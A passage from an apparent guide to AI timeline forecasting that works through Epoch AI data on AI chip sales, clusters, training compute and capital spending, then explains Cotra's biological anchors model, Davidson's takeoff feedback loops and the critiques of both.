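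The forecaster should report the whole range of slopes, say which one they prefer, and explain why. If the slopes vary widely but in no particular direction, the longest comparable record is usually the best guide. If they change steadily as the window moves forward, as DRAM's did, the forecaster should look for a physical or economic cause before deciding how much weight to give the recent years. It also helps to refit the trend without the newest point. If the forecast date moves by more than a few years, the forecast depends on a single machine or a single quarter's sales.

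The fit should exclude projected values. A chart should show them as a dashed line that begins at the last measured point, labeled with the forecaster's name and the year. Drawn this way, Kurzweil's clock-speed chart would have had a solid line ending in 2001, and readers could have seen that the values for the next 15 years came from an industry plan.

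## Gathering current figures for AI chips, clusters and spending

Once the forecaster has chosen a metric and a window, the next job is to fill in current numbers. Most of them come from Epoch AI, which often expresses computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The main series looked like this in November 2026:

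| Series | Latest value | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 9 × 10^10 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar (end of 2025) | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold in total by the end of 2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips | 68–75 million terabytes per second | 4.0- to 4.5-fold | 5.5–6 months |
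| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known run) | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | Close to $1 trillion a year for AI as a whole | 1.7-fold | 1.3 years |

### Performance per dollar of AI chips

The 49% growth rate comes from estimates of what companies bought. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak computing power of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell in large numbers count the most. To compare chips across number formats, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which makes an 8-bit operation count half as much as a 16-bit one. The result rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar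 in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Dividing the later figure by 16 gives the value in the table.

Three years is a short record, but performance per dollar also rose 49% a year over the nine years from 2016 to late 2025. The GB300, Nvidia's best-selling AI chip in late 2025, cost about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and offered about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Some of that gain will not recur, because it came from adding special multiplication circuits, which the P100 lacked.

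Other estimates are lower. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) implies a doubling time of about 2.6 years. Estimates also depend on which price is used. In another comparison, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-chip server by eight and adjusted it with an industry price index. The newer series leaves out the server and adjusts for consumer prices.

The newer series has a weakness in how it prices chips from different companies. Nvidia sells its chips to others at a large markup, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers and pay little more than the cost of making them. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e therefore offers two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or roughly $2,500 per H100-equivalent.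 Google pays about $4,400 for the same computing power in TPU v6e chips. If spending moved from Nvidia to Google, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip had improved.

Hardware prices are also easy to confuse with the price of using AI. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. That decline reflects better algorithms and smaller models as well as cheaper hardware, so a forecaster who used it as a hardware trend and then added algorithmic progress would count the algorithmic gains twice.

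### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI estimates the number in four steps:

1. It takes the revenue from computing products that Nvidia reports each quarter and removes a few percent for software and cloud services.
2. It divides the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales.
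3. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price, which gives the number of chips.
4. It multiplies that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100.

For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold $23.3 billion worth of B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips. Each has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they amount to 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

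Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses various methods for other companies. For Google, it starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, and estimates the chips' price from production costs and Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon.

This approach has the same main weakness as the older shipment counts, since the number of units depends on estimates of revenue and price. If the assumed price is 20% too low, the count is 25% too high. Prices are uncertain even for the H100 and its successor, the H200. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold four million of these chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's own revenue figures imply a price closer to $30,000. Nvidia's financial quarters also do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI reassigns sales to calendar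 quarters by assuming they were steady within each financial quarter.

Epoch AI's count covers only chips built for AI, and it measures computing power instead of transistors. Epoch AI publishes its methods and, where it can, gives 90% intervals, most of which run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Forecasters can also check the totals against company statements, which was hard to do with Kurzweil's shipment data.

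In one such check, Epoch AI's model came fairly close to Nvidia's own sales figures. Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had sold 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If every Blackwell chip had the speed of a B300, Nvidia's figures would imply about 8% more total computing power than the model does. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, an 8% error in the total equals about one month of growth. However, the check doesn't test the model's estimates for other companies, such as Google or Amazon.

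### Total computing power sold and in use

The estimated growth rate of AI chip sales depends on the years measured. Using data from 2022 on, Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its newer estimate is 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The difference comes largely from 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A million-fold increase would take about 12 years at the older rate and 15 at the newer one.

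The newer rate is the better starting point because it leaves out a surge that is unlikely to be typical. It is also close to the rate in Epoch AI's longer record of Nvidia chips alone, in which their total computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

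Chips in use lag behind chips sold because data center operators need time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI does not subtract failed or retired chips. This omission matters little while the total is growing quickly, but it would matter more if sales leveled off.

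A forecaster who needs a figure for the end of 2026 has to extrapolate. According to the same Epoch AI essay, the total roughly tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the total will reach about 53 million.

Any one AI developer can use only part of this computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of what was running worldwide, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. OpenAI's capacity thus grew about fourfold a year, faster than the world total. Epoch AI made the estimate by converting the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centers into a number of chips, which includes those used for research and serving users as well as training.

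### Memory bandwidth

AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked next to the processor. Epoch AI multiplies the number of AI chips sold of each type by that type's memory bandwidth, and finds that the total has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. This range reflects only uncertainty about which versions of some chips customers bought, so it understates the overall uncertainty, which also includes errors in the number of chips sold.

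The hardest part was separating sales of the H100 from those of the H200, which has much faster memory, because Nvidia reports them together. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share followed an S-curve and fitted the curve to six pieces of evidence, including news reports and statements by Nvidia. It estimated that the H200 rose from about 5% of the two chips' combined sales in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025.

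Peak FLOP/s may now understate growth in the capacity to run AI models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure uses an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A forecaster who expects AI systems to do large amounts of work, rather than just to exist, has reason to prefer the agent figure, though one year is too short to establish a trend.

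### What the memory shortage does to prices

Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, were among the main limits on AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. DRAM prices rose in 2026, and so did GPU rental prices, which Epoch AI reported in May were up about 30% that year. It attributes the increase mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the memory shortage is at most part of the cause. At the long-run rate of improvement, a 30% price rise cancels about eight months of progress in computing per dollar.

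The effect of dearer memory on the price of a chip depends on how the chip maker responds. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and Epoch AI puts the cost of HBM at $10–20 per gigabyte. At $15, the memory costs about $2,100, in a chip that sold for around $25,600 in 2025. Suppose the price of HBM doubles:

- If Nvidia passes on only the extra cost, the chip's price rises 8%, and performance per dollar falls by about the same percentage.
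- If Nvidia adds its usual markup, keeping 75% of the price as gross margin, the chip's price rises by about $8,500, or 33%, and performance per dollar falls 25%.

The chip does the same amount of calculation in both cases. A price-based series would show a setback, while a count of computing power shipped would keep rising as long as buyers kept paying. If spending grows 70% in a year when performance per dollar does not improve, companies still buy 1.7 times as much computing power as the year before. Shipments kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter, double the second quarter's total.

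The 49% growth rate does not include any of this, because the series stops at the end of 2025. Extending it with the same method might not capture the shortage either, because Epoch AI gives most chips a single price, based on what buyers paid when the chip first shipped in volume, and does not update it. A fixed price would also distort the shipment estimates. If Nvidia raised a chip's price by a third and the model kept the old price, the extra revenue would look like a third more chips. A forecaster updating these series during a shortage should check the prices before interpreting a jump in sales.

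### The largest clusters

A shortage affects everyone who buys chips, but a forecast of the largest training runs also depends on how much computing power one developer can assemble in one place. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They counted only systems on a single campus with at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system at the time. They then fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating:

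| Property of leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold |
| Power needed | 2.0-fold |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold |

These rates show how much of the growth came from spending more. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives growth in performance per dollar of about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending supplied 70% of the growth in performance and better value for money supplied 30%. If developers had spent the same amount on each new leading system, performance would have doubled in

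ln 2 / ln(2.5 / 1.9) = 2.5 years

instead of nine months. The longer figure is sensitive to small errors, because it depends on the ratio of two similar rates. The 90% interval for performance growth is 2.4- to 2.7-fold a year. With cost growth held at 1.9-fold, this interval gives a doubling time of anywhere from two to three years.

The table also shows why computing gets cheaper more slowly than chips get faster. If the cost of a system grows 1.9-fold a year and the number of chips grows 1.6-fold, the cost per chip rises about 19% a year. That offsets more than a third of the gain from better performance per chip.

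The choice of systems affects these results. In March 2025 the leading supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. It had more than 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019. Performance therefore grew about 1.9-fold a year from one record holder to the next, compared with the 2.5-fold trend. Pilz and colleagues found that several large systems from 2017 and 2018 were far above the trend for later years. They suggest that these machines, which mostly served scientific research, may not be comparable to later ones. Their dataset also covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, so they may have missed some large systems.

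Growth has been faster since Colossus opened. Epoch AI reports that the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, the current leader, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the record had grown 2.5-fold a year from the original Colossus, it would have been about 920,000 in November 2026. These newer estimates use satellite images and building permits, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says they cover about 44% of the world's AI computing power.

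Construction plans suggest somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI expects Hyperion, a data center Meta is building, to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest data center then, the record for capacity will have doubled about every 11 months from now. Growth could be slower if construction falls behind schedule, or faster if a developer expands another site, which is still possible because a gigawatt-scale data center takes only about two years to build.

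### Training compute of leading models

Training compute has grown faster than any of the hardware series. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The estimate is based on models that ranked among the top five in training compute and covers about a 10,000-fold increase since 2020. Epoch AI also estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives a 1.4-fold annual improvement in compute per dollar, which is between the 1.3-fold implied by the supercomputer data and the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI found for chips. The three estimates cover different periods and costs, but together they suggest that 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year is a reasonable range.

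This series is weakest for the most recent models. Epoch AI says it has limited data after early 2025 on closed models, which their developers do not release for others to run. The largest training run it has been able to estimate is still that of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Forecasters therefore have no direct measurement of the compute used to train the leading closed models of 2026.

Two rough calculations can fill the gap. If the largest run grew fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s, so Colossus 2 could also do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at one-third utilization. One site therefore now has enough hardware for a run as large as the trend predicts. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such a run has taken place, and several companies share Colossus 2. For now, a forecast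 should treat 5 × 10^26 FLOP as a lower bound on the largest run and 4 × 10^27 as a guess.

### Capital spending

The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In the United States, investment in data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI.

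These figures help check the chip data. Computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar grew 45% a year before adjusting for inflation. Dividing 2.5 by 1.45 implies that chip spending grew about 72% a year, very close to the growth in capital spending. The cloud companies report their capital spending in their accounts, so the match is some evidence that the chip estimates are about right. The evidence is not conclusive because capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and computers unrelated to AI.

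Dividing a capital budget by the price of a chip overestimates how many chips it will buy, because servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the cost, according to Epoch AI. Electricity needs are also roughly double what the chips draw.

### Supply limits to 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030, assuming the trends they found continued. It would have two million chips, hardware worth $200 billion and a performance of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, about 100 times that of Colossus in 2025. It would need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They considered the chips and the money attainable but thought power was likely to be the main constraint.

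So far, power has not held back growth. Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, faster than in the earlier data. The largest sites are now close to one gigawatt. At that rate, the record would reach about 20 gigawatts by mid-2030, more than twice the figure that already worried Pilz and colleagues. Developers may avoid needing so much power in one place by spreading a training run over several sites. If the power available to a developer stopped growing, its computing power would increase only as chips became more efficient. Chip efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, so computing power would double every 2.4 years, almost exactly the same rate as with flat spending.

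Memory and packaging could limit the number of chips sooner. In 2025, factories made more processors than could be turned into AI chips with the available HBM and packaging capacity. Chip designers can get more of both by outbidding other customers, but if AI chips already use half of the world's supply of a component, taking the other half allows only one more doubling. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand production of the component or designers use less of it per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on AI chip components covers the shares that four large designers used through the end of 2025. Those shares can help estimate how much more of the supply AI chips could take, but a forecast to 2030 also needs an estimate of how fast memory and packaging companies will build new factories.

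Money may be the firmest limit by the end of the decade. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of that year, so further growth would increasingly depend on borrowing or new investors. Lenders have been willing so far, and Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a plan by Broadcom and two investment firms to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion is for a one-gigawatt project. If every gigawatt costs that much, the whole plan will cost more than $700 billion.

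Growth at the current rate cannot continue for long, though. If AI capital spending is $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 70% a year, it will exceed $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI argues that spending on this scale would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The leading developers could also reach the limit of the world's compute supply within a few years. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings each year, while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

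Longer projects could slow growth earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies prefer to scale up in stages, checking whether each pays off before committing to the next. Renting a few chips took little time, but new data centers and chip factories take years, so each stage now takes longer. Large data centers take two years to build, which suggests that lead times are not yet a severe constraint, at least for buildings.

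*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates how sharply growth in computing power could slow once funding stops growing. It assumes that the largest training systems of 2028 will cost $140 billion and perform 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, about 2,000 times as much as those of 2022. After that, computing power would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050. The 2028 assumption looks high for a single site, since Hyperion's planned capacity is only about a quarter as large, though a developer could combine several sites. The 1.4-fold rate is easier to defend because current data on chips, supercomputers and training costs support a range of 1.3- to 1.5-fold.

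## Turning a computing trend into a date

To get a date from the amount of compute developers have and its growth rate, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI. Nobody has trained one, so nobody has measured this requirement. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model therefore uses a probability distribution instead of a single number. She used "transformative AI" to mean roughly a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that asked her to report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She released the report as a draft and cautioned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of its inputs were still unsettled.

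### The requirement as a distribution

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. She made six estimates, each tied to a biological quantity, or "anchor":

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Calculation that a human brain performs during childhood |
| Short-horizon neural network | Training a network comparable to the brain, with up to about 1,000 seconds of experience per training example |
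| Medium-horizon neural network | The same, with longer examples |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same, with the longest examples |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome suggests, on long examples |
| Evolution | Calculation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved |

The three neural-network anchors share one formula:

training compute = compute to run the model for one second × seconds per example × number of examples

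The "horizon" is the amount of experience a model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while a model learning to plan a research project might have to work for days first. Suppose a model takes 10^16 FLOP to run for one second and needs 22 trillion examples, which was Cotra's median estimate. With one-second examples, training takes 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP. If each example lasts 10,000 seconds, just under three hours, training takes 10,000 times as much.

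Each anchor is a distribution, and Cotra combined all six in a weighted average, giving them 90% of the weight and keeping 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. The combined distribution runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, with roughly even odds that 10^35 would be enough.

### The hardware price forecast

The next step is to estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year. Cotra measured hardware by the FLOP a dollar buys in an actual training run, so her figure already allows for utilization. She estimated 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10^17 in 2025. She expected the figure to level off at around 10^24 late in the century.

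The 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise between two trends. From about 2008 to 2018, FLOP per dollar had doubled every three to four years, compared with every one to two years under the older trend. Cotra thought the recent trend was probably more informative, because it was likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of technology, and she did not want to extrapolate from ten slow years to a period several times as long. An adviser also told her that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was so much better than the V100 it replaced that it might fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

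She also listed where the gains might come from over roughly 20 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes her list as a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from designing chips for deep learning, and a factor of 8 from economic changes. The factor of 6 combines a factor of 2 from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and a factor of 3 from moving less data around. The economic gains would come if chips improve more slowly, because manufacturers could then spread research costs over more units, sell each design for longer and make it in larger volumes. Together these multiply to a 144-fold gain, or one doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate she used.

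Cotra had little confidence in this part of her work. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes her as calling it the estimate most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's own forecasts. She trusted it most up to about 2040, after which it relied on unknown improvements or a new technology such as optical computing.

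### Spending and algorithms

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She based her 2040 estimate on how much large technology companies could raise. Several already held more than $50 billion in cash, and she thought one might borrow 10–50% of its market value for a project this promising. A company could then spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the total to 2–10 times the cost of the final run, leaving about $100 billion for that run.

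Spending must double every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years. Cotra rounds this to two years in her text, while Hadshar lists the value in Cotra's model as 2.5. Spending eventually reaches a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year. Cotra based the cap on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost 3.6% over its four peak years.

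Algorithmic progress reduces the compute requirement. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She used a longer halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that does not exist yet. She also capped the total gain at one to five orders of magnitude. She allowed the least gain for the anchors with low requirements, since a method that already needs little compute has less room to improve. She spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

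The model then adds up, over the anchors, each anchor's weight times the probability that affordable compute is enough:

P(year) = Σ weight × P(2020 requirement ≤ affordable compute × algorithmic gain since 2020)

Her best-guess inputs gave an 8% probability that somebody could afford the compute by 2030, rising to 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Treating these as probabilities of arrival assumes that developers would turn that compute into a working system without much delay.

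### A simplified case by hand

The calculation is short if a single bell curve replaces the six anchors. Let the logarithm (base 10) of the requirement follow a normal distribution with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 4.5, a width that roughly reproduces Cotra's 8% for 2030. Let the compute requirement halve every three years through better algorithms. For 2040:

1. Fifteen years after 2025, the price has halved six times, so a dollar buys 64 × 4 × 10^17, or 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP.
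2. Spending has doubled six times, from $1 billion to $64 billion. This is well below the cap, which is about $380 billion by then.
3. The product is 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP.
4. Algorithms have had 20 years to improve since 2020, which is 6.7 halvings, or a factor of about 100. Effective compute is therefore 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms.
5. The logarithm of that number is 32.2, which is 2.8 below the median. Dividing by 4.5 gives 0.62 standard deviations, and a normal distribution has 27% of its probability below that point.

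| Year | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the largest run | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Effective compute (2020 FLOP) | Probability that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $4 billion | 10 | 6.5 × 10^28 | 8% |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $64 billion | 100 | 1.7 × 10^32 | 27% |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10^20 | $510 billion | 1,000 | 2.1 × 10^35 | 53% |

The spending cap takes effect in about 2047. Until then, effective compute grows 2.2-fold a year, or 0.34 orders of magnitude. A tenfold error in any of the starting values therefore shifts the whole table by about three years.

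### Cotra's 2022 corrections

Cotra found an error of almost exactly that size two years later. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she concluded that 10^17 FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low for 2020, for three reasons:

- Her reference chip was the V100, which was already on its way out. The A100 offered two to three times as much computing per dollar.
- She had used a rental price of about $1 an hour, but large companies paid two to three times less.
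- She had assumed one-third utilization, and developers had since reached about 50%.

Using the middle of each range gives a correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. This raises her 2025 figure from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

She kept the 2.5-year halving time. Bulk discounts and better utilization are one-time gains, so they affect the starting level, not the slope. The A100 is harder to classify because she had already cited it in 2020 as a reason to expect faster growth. The same chip therefore influenced both the slope and the level of the forecast, as the newest point in a series tends to do.

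The correction had little effect on Cotra's forecast. She listed her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner roughly in order of importance, and the correction came last. Her first reason was that she now set a lower bar for the AI's abilities. She thought an AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough, since it could speed up the development of everything else. Her overall median moved from 2050 to 2040.

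### Davidson's feedback loops

If AI can speed up research, fixed growth rates may not hold. In Cotra's model, hardware prices fall on a fixed schedule however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) keeps the compute requirement but replaces the steady trends in hardware and algorithms with semi-endogenous growth models. In these models, which come from economics, progress depends on the amount of research done, and each improvement takes more research than the last.

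In its simplest form, the hardware part of such a model is:

price-performance = constant × (cumulative research)^*r*

The exponent *r*, which measures the returns to research, is the number of times price-performance doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If cumulative research has been doubling every ten years and price-performance every two, *r* is 5.

Suppose AI suddenly doubles the amount of hardware research done each year, on top of the usual growth. The stock of past research is still the same, so price-performance does not immediately start doubling twice as fast. After ten years, cumulative research is 1.5 times what it would have been, or 0.58 of a doubling. Multiplying by *r* gives 2.9 extra doublings of price-performance, equal to nearly six years of progress at the old rate. In the very long run, the gain approaches five doublings, or ten years of progress.

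The returns also determine whether the process can feed itself. If AIs did all the hardware research, and the amount they did grew in proportion to price-performance, then:

growth rate of price-performance ∝ (price-performance)^(1 – 1/*r*)

The growth rate rises as chips get better if *r* is above 1, but falls if *r* is below 1, even though the number of researchers keeps growing. A forecaster has to estimate *r* from past research spending and chip improvements, and should use a lower value for the future if the technology is approaching physical limits. Chip factories also take years to build, so better designs reach data centers much later than better training methods do.

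Davidson's other major change was to let AI contribute before it can do everything. He estimated that training an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all cognitive tasks, would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, and he interpolated between those two points. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth of the hand-worked case, a 10,000-fold increase would take almost 12 years, during which partly capable AI would be speeding up research.

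AI speeds up research only slightly at first. If AI does 20% of the work at almost no cost and people spread themselves over the rest, research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes late in the automation process. Investment adds another feedback loop. As Alexander explains in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model includes a "wakeup" date, when investors realize how valuable AI is and spending on compute starts to rise much faster.

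According to Alexander's later essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), these changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. That is a large shift for changes that don't affect the size of the requirement. It depends on returns to research that nobody has measured under anything like these conditions.

### Where compute enters current forecasts

Some later models stay close to Cotra's design. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also combines investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress, but it derives its compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's compute and its errors, instead of from biology. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) puts newer growth rates into Davidson's model, along with estimates of how much research today's AI can automate. In both, a user can change the growth of compute and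 see how the date changes.

Many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 instead extend a measure of what AI systems can do, such as the length of the software tasks they complete. The simplest version plots this time horizon by date and extends the trend to find when it will reach a month or a year. This method doesn't use a compute figure, but it still assumes that compute will keep growing as it did over the period used to fit the trend.

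This assumption can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months while effective compute grows tenfold a year. If effective compute drives the horizon, each doubling takes about 3.2 times as much of it. If spending then levels off and training compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, while algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year and the horizon takes almost ten months to double. Extrapolating from calendar time alone would miss this slowdown. The slowdown could be even larger, because developers also need compute to find better algorithms.

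The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tries to make these dependencies explicit. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it considers brain-based compute forecasts and revenue forecasts before choosing to extrapolate capabilities directly. Its model's first milestone is an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. The model estimates this date from the trend in time horizons, but relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. The forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon full coding automation requires. This threshold plays the same role as the compute requirement in Cotra's model and is also largely a matter of judgment.

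The AI Futures model uses compute in three ways. Training compute, multiplied by software efficiency, determines how capable the AI is. A second stock of compute runs the experiments researchers use to improve that efficiency, and a third runs the AI systems that help write the code. The forecaster supplies the growth of all three, so a slowdown in chip supply delays the milestone in more than one way. Unlike Davidson's model, this one does not let AI speed up hardware research or chip production. It treats chip supply as an outside trend, as Cotra did, and AI speeds up its own progress through software.

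Experiments also limit how much a coding speed-up can accelerate research. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that took 100 days takes 55, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the pace unless researchers got more compute or learned to choose better experiments. A forecast that applies a measured coding speed-up to AI progress as a whole therefore implicitly assumes that compute for experiments is not a bottleneck.

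Compute is most deeply buried in forecasts based on revenue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objects to these because it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI. They also contain a hidden claim about hardware, because AI companies earn most of their money by running models on chips:

revenue = compute used to serve customers × revenue per unit of compute

A forecaster who expects revenue to grow 100-fold while the compute behind it grows tenfold is predicting that each unit of compute will generate ten times as much revenue. Better models or more efficient software might make that happen. Separating the two factors at least shows how much revenue per unit of compute must rise, and lets readers check whether chip makers could supply the tenfold increase in compute.

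### Does biology constrain the date?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected the method behind Cotra's model, calling it a trick that never works. He did not believe that the compute used by brains or evolution is much of a guide to what an artificial system needs. He also expected progress to come from new methods that could not be expressed as steady efficiency gains in old ones. On this view, measuring the compute requirement in 2020 FLOP is like measuring the engine power needed to fly an airplane using the methods of 1900, when people lacked the knowledge to build one.

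In the discussion below the essay, Carl Shulman replied that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labor applied to AI had grown by only a few. He thought compute deserved the most attention in a forecast because it had changed the most. Vanessa Kosoy answered that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year. She doubted that any feasible amount of compute would let the older methods match the newer ones.

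Paul Christiano described some evidence from chess in the same discussion. With modern algorithms, an entrant could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute. With modern hardware, the winner could have spent well over 1,000 times less on compute. Hardware therefore seems to matter more. But algorithms matter more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old ones barely improve with more compute. This supports Yudkowsky's point that if the methods of 2020 could never produce a transformative AI at any practical scale, the requirement in 2020 FLOP has no useful meaning.

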